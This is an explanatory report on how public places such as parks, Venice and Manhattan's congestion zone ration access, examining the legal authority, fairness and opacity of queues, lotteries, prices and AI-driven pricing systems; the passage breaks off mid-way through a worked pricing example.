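# AI Systems That Ration Access to Public Places: What Makes Them Legitimate

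## What it means to ration a public place, and what makes it legitimate

Rationing a public place means limiting how many people may use it at a given time and deciding who they are. Park agencies do this when they issue a set number of permits for a river or trail, and cities do it when they charge people to drive or walk in. Venice began charging day visitors €5 on its busiest days in 2024, and by the second year over 720,000 people were paying, according to *Venice began charging day-trippers 5 euros to walk in* (Science Blog Editorial Team, 2026). *The destinations fighting back against overtourism* (Teeling, 2026) puts 80 percent of tourists in 10 percent of destinations, so the pressure behind such schemes is very uneven.

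### Why free entry already rations

The economic argument goes back to Arthur Pigou and Frank Knight, whom *Tolls for Dynamic Equilibrium Flows* (2026) credits with early work on tolls. Suppose a trip through a city centre takes 10 minutes on an empty road, and every 100 cars an hour add one minute. With 2,000 cars an hour, the trip takes 30 minutes. A driver deciding whether to go weighs those 30 minutes against the value of the trip. But one more car also delays each of the other 2,000 by a hundredth of a minute, or 20 minutes in all, and its driver bears none of that delay. If a trip takes t(n) minutes when there are n cars, an extra car adds t(n) + n·t′(n) minutes to total travel time, while its driver counts only t(n). A Pigouvian toll charges for the difference, n·t′(n).

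Without a toll or a limit, people keep coming to a road or beach until crowding deters the next person. Crowding therefore rations access too, by keeping away the people who mind it most or have the least time to lose. Any deliberate rule has to improve on that outcome, which nobody chose, but it doesn't have to match an imaginary place with room for everybody.

Crowding does more than take up people's time. *Allocating Recreation with Fairness at the Forefront* (Phillips, Rice and colleagues, 2024), a planning guidebook based on a research review and interviews with 50 US recreation managers, reports worries about worn campsites and trails, disturbed wildlife and spoiled visits. Managers of these places face two separate decisions. The capacity limit is the number of people or vehicles they will admit at one time or on one day, and the allocation rule determines who gets the places. The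 toll arithmetic above does not settle who should go without.

### The four allocation rules

Almost every scheme uses one of four rules or some mixture of them.

- A queue serves whoever comes first, on site or online when bookings open. One rural office of the US Bureau of Land Management keeps 15 percent of its non-commercial river permits for people who come to the office in the last week before a trip.
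- A lottery draws at random among applicants. One western US state draws for big-game hunting permits and weights the odds by how each hunter fared in earlier years.
- A price admits whoever will pay it. New York charges drivers $9 to enter the busiest part of Manhattan.
- A priority rule puts people with a stated attribute or a high score first. For decades the town of Greenwich, Connecticut, admitted only residents and their guests to its beach park.

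In *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (2022), the computer scientist Sanmay Das takes a similar list from the political theorist Jon Elster, who studied how hospitals, draft boards and similar institutions hand out scarce goods and burdens. Das then divides priority by welfare into three versions. An institution can put the neediest first, as transplant systems do with the sickest patients. It can pick those who will be best off afterwards, as some elite schools do. Or it can seek the greatest gain, as in battlefield triage. If a city had to ration a shaded park in a heatwave, neediest-first would favour people in the hottest flats, while greatest-gain would favour those whose health a few hours of shade would improve most. Many people would be in only one of these groups.

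Unlike a queue or a lottery, the greatest-gain rule depends on prediction. It needs two estimates for every person, one with the place and one without it, and nobody will ever observe both outcomes. Das sees machine learning as a natural tool for making these estimates, but warns that human behaviour is often hard to predict and that records on some groups are thin. Das deliberately leaves out markets, so the framework does not cover pricing, which already relies heavily on live data in public places.

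### Two kinds of legitimacy

Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a decision-maker has the right to decide and decides properly. Justified legitimacy is the decision-maker's actual right to decide, judged by law or moral argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces the belief account to the sociologist Max Weber, who held that such belief comes from tradition, faith in particular rulers and trust in legality. The political theorist David Beetham took a middle position, that power is legitimate when people's own beliefs would justify it, not simply when they believe it is legitimate. This difference matters for software that nobody can inspect, because visitors may be content with a booking system that they would reject by their own standards if they knew how it worked.

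A restriction on a public place can have local approval and still be unconstitutional, as happened in Greenwich, Connecticut. In 1944 a town meeting approved a policy reserving a beach park, which the town was about to buy, for residents, taxpayers, lessees and their guests. The town wrote the restriction into an ordinance in 1977. In 1994 a gate employee turned away Brenden Leydon, who lived in neighbouring Stamford and had no beach pass. Leydon sued, and in *Brenden P. Leydon v. Town of Greenwich et al* (2001) the Connecticut Supreme Court struck down the ordinance under the free speech and association guarantees of the federal and state constitutions.

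The trial court had found no evidence that Leydon went to the park to express anything, but the higher court held that this did not matter. Parks are traditional places of assembly and debate, where government may limit expression only by narrowly tailored rules that leave other channels open. A plaintiff may also challenge a law that reaches a substantial amount of protected conduct, even if the plaintiff's own conduct was not protected.

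The evidence that locals liked the rule is the 1944 vote and half a century of enforcement, which is weaker than a survey would be. Still, after the ruling the town's selectmen voted 2–1 to make out-of-towners buy more than $400 in seasonal permits, with no day pass, in effect replacing a priority rule with a price, as the Associated Press reported in *Wealthy town to charge beach visitors*. The radio station WSHU reported in *Pandemic Restrictions Revive Controversial Conn. Beach Access Case* (2020) that some Connecticut shoreline towns were again restricting beaches to residents on weekends, this time because of COVID-19.

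The New York toll has the opposite problem. Two suburban counties fought it, and a federal appeals court refused to pause it, as Uebelacker (2026) reports in *Second Circuit rejects last-ditch bid to pause NYC congestion toll*. The toll is in force, but some of the people who pay it resent it. Sometimes both kinds of legitimacy are in doubt. Since January 2026, visitors who live outside the United States have paid an extra fee at national parks, and their annual pass costs more than three times what residents pay. Opponents call the higher charges unfair and have challenged them in court (Woodall's Campground Magazine, *Lawsuit Filed Over Higher Nat. Park Fees for Foreign Visitors*, 2026).

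Perceived legitimacy is hard to measure because people also like rules that favour them. In the research that Phillips and colleagues reviewed, visitors who thought a system fair were more likely to support it, but those who expected to get a place tended to support it whether or not they thought it fair. A high approval rating among permit holders is therefore weak evidence that a system is justified, or even that they think it fair.

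### Two kinds of fairness

Procedural fairness concerns how a decision is made, and distributive fairness concerns who ends up with what. A flat $10 entry fee treats everyone identically at the gate but may still distribute access to the park unfairly. *Robust Dynamic Pricing and Admission Control with Fairness Guarantees* (2026) makes the point that even a uniform price for a service can produce systematic gaps in access, because groups differ in how they react to prices, how much congestion they tolerate, and how readily they drop out. An equal-odds lottery has the same weakness at the application stage, because the odds are equal only among those who apply. Managers in the guidebook interviews described online-only systems, application fees and language as barriers to applying.

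An indefensible procedure can also produce an acceptable distribution. An official who hands out permits on a whim might, by luck, give them to a balanced mix of people.

Fairness and legitimacy are distinct, and philosophers disagree about how they are related. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Rawls holds that legitimacy makes weaker demands than justice, so an institution can be legitimate but unjust. For Philip Pettit, a just order is illegitimate if the state imposes it improperly. On Rawls's view, a park agency could be entitled to set an access rule even if the rule is somewhat unfair. Pettit's view implies that even an agency that divides access fairly acts illegitimately if it had no right to do so or did so in the wrong way.

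### Four degrees of automation

A car park at a park entrance is enough to show how much can change when software takes over part of the decision.

| Degree | Price at the gate | What a visitor can know beforehand | Question that first arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | $10 every day | The exact price, months ahead | May the operator restrict entry at all, and is price the right allocation rule? |
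| Published timetable | $15 on summer weekends, $5 otherwise | The exact price for any date | Who cannot move their visit to a cheaper time? |
| Published formula driven by live data | $5, plus $1 for every ten percentage points above half full | How the operator arrives at the price, but not what it will be on arrival | How far and how fast may a price or quota move? |
| Learning system | Whatever the software expects will keep the car park just under full | At most, the goal the operator gave the software | Will people accept a machine's decision, who gives reasons and hears appeals, and how can anyone test it? |

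A learning system needs legal authority, as a flat fee does. It also increases the worry about people who cannot shift their visit, because it gives them no timetable to plan around. The same degrees apply to quotas, since software can shut the gate at a certain level of crowding instead of raising the price.

The published formula and the learning system are both adaptive systems, meaning software that changes a price, quota or rule by itself in response to data. They differ in who writes the formula. San Francisco's SFpark scheme adjusted parking-meter rates according to how full the blocks had been, using a formula motorists could look up. But Fabusuyi and Hampshire (2018), cited in *Resolving the Mobility-Equity-Emissions Trilemma* (2026), criticized it as slow because it did not follow demand in real time. The trade-off is that drivers cannot know a price before leaving home if it changes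 with demand minute by minute.

*Resolving the Mobility-Equity-Emissions Trilemma* also describes a learning system by Pandey and colleagues (2020), who used deep reinforcement learning to set tolls on express lanes with several entry points. The program tries a toll, observes the traffic that follows, receives a score, and adjusts a neural network so that tolls with better scores become more likely. Engineers write the scoring rule, which can reward revenue, low total travel time, or a mixture, so the political choice is in that rule. An official can find out whether the program was rewarded for raising money or for keeping traffic moving, even though no line of the code explains why the toll is $12 at 8:40.

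### Three sources of opacity

Opacity is people's inability to learn how a decision was reached. It has three sources, and each needs a different remedy.

Secrecy is the simplest form of opacity. The operator or its supplier withholds the method to protect a commercial product or to stop people gaming the system, and disclosing the method removes this kind of opacity. The sociologist Jenna Burrell listed deliberate concealment first among three forms of opacity, in a paper outlined in Virginia Tech's *Reading Group Summary* (2019).

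Disclosure helps much less with complexity. Burrell's list also includes the fact that reading code is a specialist skill, and even specialists struggle to work out the reason for a large neural network's decision from its millions of numbers. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford object to the common assumption that seeing a system means knowing how it works and being able to govern it. A city could post its entire toll-setting model online without helping drivers understand their tolls.

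Constant change is a less familiar problem. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) discusses cases where a system gives a different output for the same input after an update, and even expert users cannot say why. There may be no log of the change, or the record may be in technical documents that no one has time to read, or in a form too abstract to use. This problem does not arise when a price moves under a published formula, because anyone with the occupancy figure can recalculate it, but it does arise when the formula itself changes.

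An operator that buys its software may not know when the software's decisions have changed. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) had language models from five providers decide whether to fund startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university, and repeated the exercise over 13 months. Of four models tested in September 2025, only one was still available under its old name a year later, and its bias pattern had changed significantly. Its preference for graduates of elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size. Funding startups is very different from admitting people to a park, so the numbers do not carry over, but the same kind of change can happen wherever a city rents a model that its supplier can alter.

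None of this requires AI. Managers told Phillips and colleagues that moving from local, manual permit systems to automated national booking websites had in some cases made it harder to explain to visitors why a limit existed and how the system worked.

### Why public places are a special case

Airlines vary their fares constantly, and dynamic pricing raises their revenue by an estimated 1 to 4 percent over traditional pricing, according to *Robust Dynamic Pricing and Admission Control with Fairness Guarantees*. Travellers complain but buy the ticket, or try another airline. A public place differs from an airline in what people expect, what alternatives they have, and who runs it.

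People expect to walk into a park or down a street without paying. US law supports that expectation. The Supreme Court wrote in 1939 that streets and parks have "immemorially been held in trust for the use of the public", and the Connecticut Supreme Court quoted that line in ruling against Greenwich. The expectation also shows up in surveys. Phillips and colleagues conclude that pricing is "generally not accepted for public land management", although visitors are more willing to accept fees that they believe will reduce crowding or pay for better services. So people will sometimes accept a fee, but the operator has to give them a reason.

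Public places also often have no substitute. Someone priced out of one cinema can go to another, but there is only one Venice and one Grand Canyon. People can also depend on a place for ordinary reasons. The river permits held back for walk-in applicants exist because local residents relied on that river for outdoor recreation and kept losing out to people nationwide who could book far ahead.

Finally, the operator is usually a public monopoly. Dissatisfied visitors cannot go elsewhere, so the operator faces little of the competitive pressure that a shop or an airline does, and votes, courts and complaints have to hold it accountable instead. A public operator can also be tempted to overcharge. New York's toll raised $500 million in a year for trains and buses, by Uebelacker's account, and most city treasurers would find that much money attractive. If an operator told a learning system to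 maximise revenue at a place with no substitute, the system would tend to charge the most that visitors would pay. But a public operator has duties that a private one mostly does not. Leydon could hold Greenwich to the constitution because Greenwich was a government, and a private beach club with the same rule would probably have won.

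## Establishing the authority to restrict access

A government that limits entry to a public place needs a legal basis, and the people it turns away can ask a court to check that it has one. Officials have to identify their legal power to restrict entry, set a capacity limit, consult the people affected, decide who is exempt, and publish the rule. Opponents of New York's toll for driving into central Manhattan have challenged nearly all of these steps, so the toll is more useful than most schemes for learning which challenges succeed.

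### Finding the legal power

Two governments had to agree to New York's congestion toll. In 2019 the state legislature passed the Traffic Mobility Act, which ordered the Triborough Bridge and Tunnel Authority to set up the toll. That authority is an affiliate of the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the city's subways and buses. According to the federal judge Lewis Liman (2026), in *Metropolitan Transportation Authority v. Duffy*, the legislature itself set the boundary at 60th Street and excluded the highways along both rivers. It also required the toll to raise enough, after costs, to fund $15 billion of transit projects. The New York State Bar Association's *Congestion Pricing* explains that the toll authority was to design the rest, with advice from the city's transport department.

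New York needed federal approval as well as a state law, because Congress bans tolls on federally funded highways, with a few exceptions, and some of the roads into the zone are federally funded. The state used a 1991 exception, a pilot programme for congestion pricing. In 2020 the Federal Highway Administration called the proposal "unprecedented" because it would cover a whole district, and warned that approval might be slow.

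State politics then delayed the toll. Governor Kathy Hochul had rallied for it in December 2023, but she paused it indefinitely on 5 June 2024, a few weeks before it was due to start. Trotter (2026), in *How Kathy Hochul Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Congestion Pricing*, reports that she revived it at a lower price days after Donald Trump won the presidential election. The federal government signed the agreement on 21 November 2024, and tolling began on 5 January 2025, at $9 for a car in peak hours.

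On 19 February 2025 Trump's transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, wrote to Hochul that the federal government had never had the power to approve the toll. Duffy argued that the pilot programme did not cover "cordon pricing", which leaves many drivers no free way in, and that the toll existed mainly to raise money for transit, while Congress had authorised tolls only to reduce congestion or serve other road-related goals. Operators of any new scheme should expect to hear both that the law does not allow their kind of charge and that they are using it for a purpose the law does not cover.

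Liman provisionally rejected both arguments in May 2025, and in March 2026 ruled that Duffy's letter rested on an error of law. Congress had not distinguished cordon pricing from other congestion pricing, and the statute did not stop an operator from considering revenue when setting the toll. The pilot programme's purpose, quoted in the New York State Bar Association's *Congestion Pricing in the Courts*, also supports this reading, because Congress wanted to learn how pricing affects the money available for transport as well as traffic and transit use.

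Rockland County, a suburb north-west of the city, challenged the state-level authority for the toll. Uebelacker explains that in New York only legislative bodies may impose taxes, while other public bodies can set tolls. If the toll is really a tax, the toll authority had no right to impose it. News 12 (2026) quotes the county's lawyer arguing that spending the toll revenue benefits "the regional transportation system as a whole", not the streets that the payers use.

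In *County of Rockland v. Triborough Bridge & Tunnel Auth* (2026), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, left open whether the toll was a tax. A federal statute bars federal courts from blocking state taxes when state courts offer a remedy, so if the toll were a tax, the case would have been in the wrong court. The judges assumed that it was not a tax and dismissed the remaining claims on their merits. At the hearing, Judge Sarah Merriam had sounded doubtful about the tax argument: "It's not like this fee is going to fund public schools."

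### Setting the capacity limit

Once managers have the authority to restrict access, they need to set a limit. The Interagency Visitor Use Management Council's *Visitor Capacity Guidebook* (2019) sets out a method that US federal land agencies share. It defines visitor capacity as the largest amount and the types of use that an area can take while managers still achieve the "desired conditions" there. Desired conditions are aspirations for how an area should look, feel, sound and function, and they must fit the purposes for which the government established it.

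Managers then work through four guidelines. They decide which area the number will cover, such as a whole river corridor or a single landing point. They review the law, earlier plans, monitoring data and the experience of similar places. They look for the limiting attribute, the thing that most limits how many people the area can take. Finally, they choose a number using the data, the research and their professional judgement. The council asks for more analysis when the stakes are higher and the case is more complex.

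Suppose a trail leads to a small viewpoint, and managers have decided that no more than 20 people should be there at once. People stay for 15 minutes, so the viewpoint can take 80 people an hour, or 800 in a ten-hour day. The toilets at the trailhead can serve only 600 people a day, so they are the limiting attribute, and the capacity is 600 people a day.

The capacity of 600 visitors a day holds only if people arrive evenly. If a quarter of the day's visitors come in the busiest hour, the viewpoint reaches its limit at 320 visitors a day, when 80 of them arrive in that hour. Timed entry could spread people out and bring the capacity back to 600, and more toilets could raise it to 800. A challenger can dispute any of these figures, and might argue that the managers misjudged how long people stay or chose to turn visitors away when adding a few toilets would have been enough.

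The figure of 20 is a judgement about how many people a visitor should have to share the viewpoint with, so measuring the viewpoint could not produce it. If the managers had chosen 30, the viewpoint could take 1,200 people a day. Surveys can show how visitors feel about 20 or 30 people, but someone still has to decide whose feelings count, and whether to consider people who would accept a crowd in order to get in. In *What kind of information is used*, a talk on acceptable social conditions in parks, Freimund (2023) starts from the premise that "all use causes change" and then asks how much change is acceptable and who should decide. His sources for an answer include visitors' and managers' own assessments and professional judgement "within a social/political context". Because the limit depends on a value judgement as well as on measurement, managers who present it as pure science risk a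 challenger exposing the judgement and calling it arbitrary. It is safer to state the judgement and give the reasons for it.

Writing the objective down also lets others check it later. *Park Carrying Capacity Requirements* (2016), from PEER, a US group that represents public employees on environmental matters, reproduces the relevant National Park Service policy. The policy requires plans for managing visitors to contain specific, measurable objectives, and it requires the agency to review them periodically.

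New York's federal agreement sets targets for reducing traffic rather than a maximum number of cars. The targets are 13.4 percent fewer vehicles entering the zone in the first phase, rising to 17 percent in the third, and 6.4 to 8.9 percent fewer vehicle-miles inside it. The $15 billion requirement also limits the toll, because one high enough to empty the streets would raise very little. Choosing between quieter streets and more money for trains is a value judgement too, and the legislature settled much of it in 2019.

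### Consulting the people affected

In November 2020 the Bureau of Land Management, which manages much of the federal land in the western United States, began requiring motorists to book a timed entry to the scenic drive at Red Rock Canyon, near Las Vegas, during the milder months. Visitors could book only online, and each booking cost $2 on top of the usual fee. Even people whose passes normally got them in free had to pay the $2, which went to Booz Allen Hamilton, the company that runs the government's booking website.

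A local hiker, Thomas Kotab, sued the Bureau of Land Management over the $2 reservation charge. The case depended on the Federal Lands Recreation Enhancement Act, which lists the kinds of recreation fee that agencies may charge and requires public notice of new ones. The bureau argued that the $2 was a contractor's commission, not a recreation fee. In *Kotab v. Bureau of Land Management* (2022), a federal judge in Nevada rejected this argument. The act lets an agency pay a booking company out of its recreation fees, but not pass that cost to visitors as a separate charge. Otherwise, the judge pointed out, an agency could avoid the ban on fees charged solely for parking by making people reserve a parking space and calling the $2 a commission.

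The bureau had skipped an easy requirement. Because Red Rock already charged a fee, the bureau had to publish notice in local newspapers but did not need to go through full notice and comment. The act also provided for an advisory committee to review proposed fees. The record contained only an online press release from about a month before the change.

The ruling concerned only the $2 fee and left the booking requirement in place. The judge had already dismissed Kotab's claims under other statutes. When managers later proposed a new reservation fee at Red Rock, they held public meetings, took written comments and planned to send the proposal to an advisory council, The Nevada Independent reported.

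Much of the dispute comes from the act's history. Fisher's law article *Pay to Play* traces the tension between free access and user fees to the late 1800s. Congress wrote the detailed list of permitted fees after a public backlash against an earlier programme that had let the Forest Service charge for access to undeveloped land.

New York's consultation was far more extensive. Federal officials asked in 2021 for an environmental assessment with public input, and the state agencies finished it in April 2023. Opponents still sued, arguing that the project needed a full environmental impact statement, which is a longer and more demanding study. Liman ruled in separate cases that the decision to proceed without one was reasonable. Challengers who cannot argue that officials failed to consult often argue that they studied too little, but New York's record was detailed enough to withstand that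 argument.

### Deciding who is exempt

Exemptions invite claims of discrimination. The toll exempts cars that stay inside the zone all day, while commuters from the suburbs pay to enter. Rockland and Orange counties called themselves "transit deserts". A trip from Rockland to Manhattan by public transport can take two hours or more, over twice the usual driving time without traffic, and Orange has one train line, which requires a change in New Jersey. The counties argued that the toll denied their residents equal protection, and Orange also argued that it violated the constitutional right to travel.

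The Second Circuit rejected both claims on 13 July 2026. The outcome depended largely on which test the judges applied to the toll. If a toll draws "invidious" distinctions between people, the government must show that it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which is hard to do, but a toll that is only a minor restriction on travel just has to be reasonable. The judges applied the reasonableness test and found no precedent for treating a toll as more than a minor restriction just because people depend on the route.

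Under that test, a reasonable toll must roughly match people's use of the facility, must not be excessive for the benefit it brings, and must not discriminate against interstate commerce. Orange conceded the point about commerce but argued that its drivers received no benefit, since none of the money was set aside for the streets they used. The judges answered that those who pay benefit from less traffic in the zone, and that the money need not go directly to them.

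The state had to meet an even lower standard on the discrimination claim, needing only a rational reason for its distinction. The judges thought it could reasonably find charging cars as they enter more practical than tracking every car inside the zone. They also noted that this kind of review does not let courts judge the "wisdom, fairness, or logic" of a legislature's choices. Their approval therefore leaves open whether the exemption is fair, which people in Orange County may reasonably doubt.

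The decision gives a park manager only limited support, because Orange complained that the toll discouraged driving, and people could still come by train. Keeping people out altogether is different, and the Connecticut court that opened Greenwich's beach park used a much stricter test because parks are places for speech and assembly. The right to travel would probably not help someone shut out of a park, because the Second Circuit treats it as a right to move between places, with "no bearing on access to a particular place". Federal appeals courts disagree about whether it covers travel within a single state.

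Favouring locals can be lawful. The same court had earlier upheld a bridge discount for residents of Grand Island, New York, who might cross several times a day. A discount that reflects heavier use is easier to defend than a rule barring non-residents.

### Publishing the rule and the reasons

People can obey or challenge a rule only if they can find it. New York's agreement requires the toll authority to give federal officials at least 60 days' notice of any change to the toll structure, arrange an annual audit, and report on traffic, air quality and transit use for at least ten years.

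An authority also needs to publish its reasons when it makes a decision. In April 2025, two months after his first letter and with the MTA already in court, Duffy wrote again with new grounds for ending the toll. He said that drivers would pay twice for roads their taxes had built and that people on low and middle incomes would suffer most. He also threatened to withhold federal approvals and money for New York projects. The policy arguments were serious, but Liman would not accept them as a defence of a decision that Duffy had made on other grounds. Duffy's lawyers knew of nothing in the file from before the April letter except correspondence from New Jersey.

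A park agency that sets a limit of 600 and gives erosion as its reason will have trouble arguing in court a year later that the real reason was noise.

### What is still pending in New York

Liman vacated Duffy's letters and declared that the secretary may end the agreement only on the terms written in it. He refused a permanent injunction because he saw no evidence that the government would disobey. The government appealed in June 2026. Colon (2026) reports that its lawyers say the dispute belongs in a court for contract claims, and that an agency always keeps the power to reconsider and revoke an approval. The article, *Feds Characterize Trump As Mercurial King*, is a critical account on a news site friendly to the toll.

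The Town of Hempstead, on Long Island, has a separate federal suit. According to *MTA Attorneys Accuse Feds Of Ethical Breach In Congestion Pricing Lawsuit* (Colon, 2026), the town's arguments closely resemble those the two counties lost on, and the appeals court's ruling binds the judge in the town's case wherever the arguments are the same.

| Dispute | Status at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|
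| Rockland and Orange counties against the toll | Counties lost on appeal on 13 July 2026; the court did not decide whether the toll is a tax |
| MTA against the federal government's attempt to end the toll | MTA won on 3 March 2026; the government's appeal is pending |
| Town of Hempstead against the toll | Still before the trial court in late October 2026 |

Meyer and Colon (2026), in *MTA Lawyer To Judge*, count nine suits that the MTA has defeated, while the MTA's lawyers put the number in the dozens. The toll remains in force while the appeal continues. On 18 November 2026 the federal transport department advertised $100 million in grants for reducing congestion and listed cordon pricing among the eligible schemes, but it later removed that mention from its website. Two days after the announcement, the MTA's lawyer wrote to the appeals court to ask what had changed in the government's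 priorities.

### What a law must hand over before software can change the rule

None of these rulings concerned software that sets a price or a limit, so any implications for such software are inferences. They do show where existing laws would restrict it.

The plainest obstacle is the requirement to give notice of fee changes. Under the federal recreation act, an agency must publish notice in local newspapers of a new fee "or a change to an existing recreation fee". Read literally, that would require a new notice every time software changed the price at a park gate. A legislature could solve this by letting an agency consult once on a formula and a price range, then change the price within that range without further notice. New York's 60-day rule is a little more flexible because it covers changes to the toll "structure". The toll authority could argue that a published formula is the structure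 and the hourly price is merely its result, but that argument fails if the system rewrites its own formula.

Liman left open whether the federal government could end the agreement if New York seriously breached it. Duffy never accused New York of a breach, but if the authority let software change the toll structure without notice, the government might have an argument that it lacked in 2025.

The law would also have to set the purpose of the price and probably cap it. The Second Circuit accepted a flat daily charge partly because the people who pay get less congested streets in return. Software that pushed the toll far above what keeps traffic moving would weaken that reasoning, and software rewarded for raising revenue would strengthen Rockland's claim that the toll is a tax, which only a legislature may impose.

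To manage a capacity limit, software could count people at the viewpoint, forecast arrivals and adjust the daily limit between 320 and 600 as the crowd bunches or spreads out, all to meet a standard that people chose. A law should leave changes to that standard to officials who have to consult and give reasons, because raising it from 20 people to 30 changes what the place is for. The interagency framework already lets managers adjust their actions after monitoring, provided that they document why.

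The power to grant exemptions is the riskiest to delegate. New York's exemption survived because courts accept almost any sensible reason for a distinction made by a legislature. Courts give federal agencies less leeway, judging them on the reasons they gave at the time, and state and local bodies have their own rules. If software began charging people from certain districts more because they tended to pay, the operator would need a reason for that distinction and might not have one. A cautious law would list the permitted exemptions and bar the system from adding others.

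Contracts can't fill these gaps in legal authority. An agreement covering several agencies set the $2 fee at Red Rock, so the bureau had no say in the amount, but the court still treated the fee as the bureau's own. It added that a contract cannot make a fee lawful if the statute does not authorise it. A city that buys pricing software should expect courts to rule the same way, so it needs the legal power to set every price the supplier's system might produce, and enough control to reject any of them.

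Someone also needs clear authority to switch the system off. New York Governor Kathy Hochul paused a congestion toll that the legislature had ordered, and supporters sued the state to undo the pause. U.S. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy later tried to stop the toll, and that dispute is still in court. A law that lets software set prices should name the official who can suspend the software and state the fixed price or limit that applies during the suspension.

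## Choosing between a queue, a lottery, a price and a priority list

A park agency that has the legal power to limit entry and has settled on 600 visitors a day still has to decide which 600 to admit. It can use surveys to learn which rules it will have to defend hardest, but they can't settle the choice, since a popular rule may be a bad one. Researchers have run such surveys since the 1980s, mostly with invented stories about tickets, bottled water and train seats. Few have asked about public places, so how far the answers apply there is a matter of judgement.

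### What people say about the four rules

For *Fairness and the Assumptions of Economics*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986) telephoned 191 adults in the Vancouver area and asked them about a football team with too few match-day tickets to meet demand. The owners could auction the tickets, draw names, or sell them first come, first served. Asked which was most fair, 68 percent chose the queue, 28 percent the lottery and 4 percent the auction. Asked which was least fair, 75 percent chose the auction, 18 percent the lottery and 7 percent the queue. The paper notes that ranking the methods by economic efficiency gives the opposite order, because an auction sells the tickets to the people who will pay most and a queue wastes time.

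Their companion paper, *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (1986), explains the hostility to price. Customers feel entitled to the terms they are used to, which the researchers call the reference transaction, and accept that a firm is entitled to its usual profit. A price rise that covers higher costs respects both entitlements, but one that only exploits a shortage violates the first.

The economists Bruno Frey and Werner Pommerehne (1993) asked people about a seller who might double the price of bottled water for thirsty hikers at a sightseeing point on a hot day. People thought a queue, or officials using their own judgement, fairer than raising the price, but they thought a random draw less fair than raising the price. Frey, Pommerehne and Gygi describe the fieldwork for this line of research in *Economics indoctrination or selection*. In 1987 they sent a written questionnaire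 to households picked at random from the Zurich and West Berlin telephone directories. They also gave it to 511 economics students, who were more accepting of the price rise than the public was.

The most detailed answers come from *Perception of the fairness of pricing* (Souche and Raux, 2006), which reports face-to-face interviews with 400 Lyon residents in January 2003. Each person heard one story about the fast train between Paris and Lyon and one about a company car park. For half of them the shortage was a one-off, for example because a snowstorm had cancelled two of three trains. For the other half it was permanent, because demand had outgrown the trains or the firm had built over some of its parking. Respondents rated each solution on a four-point scale, and the table gives the percentage who called it fair.

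| Solution | Train, one-off | Train, permanent | Car park, one-off | Car park, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher price, no extra places | 10 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Lottery | 17 | 4 | 17 | 12 |
| Ticket inspector or management decides | 13 | 21 | 8 | 10 |
| Queue | 37 | 33 | 68 | 69 |
| Higher price that pays for extra places | not reported | 29 | 51 | 38 |
| Priority for people with reduced mobility | 90 | 70 | 96 | 91 |
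| Compensation for people who give way | 95 | 80 | 93 | 89 |

The Lyon respondents rated each solution separately, so they could approve of several at once, whereas the Vancouver respondents had to choose. Separate ratings favor the priority rule, because giving seats to pregnant women, older people and disabled people probably takes up only a few seats on a full train, and somebody still has to decide who gets the rest.

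The only consistent finding across these surveys is that very few people accept a plain price rise as a way to share out a fixed number of places. Support for queues is less secure than the Vancouver figures suggest.

### What moves the answers

The Lyon respondents accepted a queue for parking but rejected one for the train. Souche and Raux explain this by the reference transaction, the terms people already expect. People expected to find a parking space by arriving early, but the fast train required a reservation, so a queue for seats broke those terms. A park where visitors have always walked in is probably closer to the car park, and a campsite with a booking system is closer to the train.

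People also cared far more about who received the money than about who handed out the spaces, which is relevant to any city that plans to charge. When the extra parking charge went to the firm, 7 to 10 percent thought it fair. When it went to the works council, which employees elect, 28 percent thought it fair for the permanent shortage and 37 percent for the one-off shortage. People thought letting the works council hand out the spaces was only slightly fairer than letting the managers do it.

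*How to Distribute Scarce Goods and Services* (Shaddy and Shah, 2021) gives a more general account of why the same person likes a queue for one thing and a lottery for another. It explains that people want scarce things to go to those who want them most. When some people want a thing much more than others do, waiting or paying can reveal who they are, so queues and prices seem more acceptable. When everyone wants it about equally, waiting and paying reveal little, so a lottery seems more reasonable.

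UCLA Anderson Review's *Fairness in the Allocation of Scarce Goods and Services* describes a study in which people rated six ways of renting out popular US Forest Service cabins, including early booking, bidding, and volunteering to pull weeds. People gave the highest ratings to whichever resource they thought revealed the strongest want or need, usually time. Money rated lower because the highest bidder may simply be richer. Support for time also had limits, since ratings for a food-aid scheme that required visits to a government office fell when respondents learned that some applicants worked during office hours.

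The seller's apparent power also affects how fair a price rise seems. *When Goliath sells to David* (Jauernig, Uhl and Pies, 2024) compared a carer whose wage rose 30 percent in the pandemic with a mask wholesaler who raised prices 30 percent. Participants thought the carer's gain fairer, and the researchers traced this to the belief that the wholesaler had more power. An agency that controls the only road into a canyon would presumably look more like the wholesaler. Evidence is mixed on whether people object more to a price rise when the seller is public. Frey and Pommerehne found stronger objections, but the Lyon survey found no difference.

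The effect of country is harder to isolate because each survey asked about a different good. A lottery was the second choice in Vancouver and came last in Frey and Pommerehne's study. *Benefits by Luck* (Bueno et al., 2024) studied a real lottery for new government housing in Brazil and found that neither the people who entered it nor the general public supported the method. Applicants told interviewers that the draw missed the most deserving families. On Shaddy and Shah's account, a lottery should be unpopular for housing, because a house is a much larger prize than an afternoon in a park and need for housing varies a great deal.

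In the Brazilian study, winners also supported the lottery far more than losers did. The draw was random, so winning or losing probably changed their opinions. Education has a less certain effect. Souche and Raux found almost no differences by age, gender or schooling, but *How fair is pricing perceived to be?* (Raux, Souche and Croissant, 2009) later found that more educated people preferred compensation to priority for people with reduced mobility.

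### The case for a price, with 1,000 places to fill

Economists defend price on grounds that the surveys barely cover. A higher price gives suppliers a reason to produce more, and it moves a scarce thing to the people who value it most. The supply argument works for shuttle buses and car parks, but it is weak for a canyon because nobody can build another.

Suppose a site has 1,000 free places and 4,000 people want to come. Half have lower incomes, and the most they would pay for a visit is spread evenly from €0 to €20. The other half have higher incomes, and the most they would pay is spread evenly from €0 to €30. At a price p, 100 × (20 − p) lower-income people and about 66.7 × (30 − p) higher-income people will buy a ticket. The total equals 1,000 when p is €18. At that price, the site admits 200 lower-income people, who value the visit at €19 on average, and 800 higher-income people, who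 value it at €24 on average. Together, they value their visits at €23,000.

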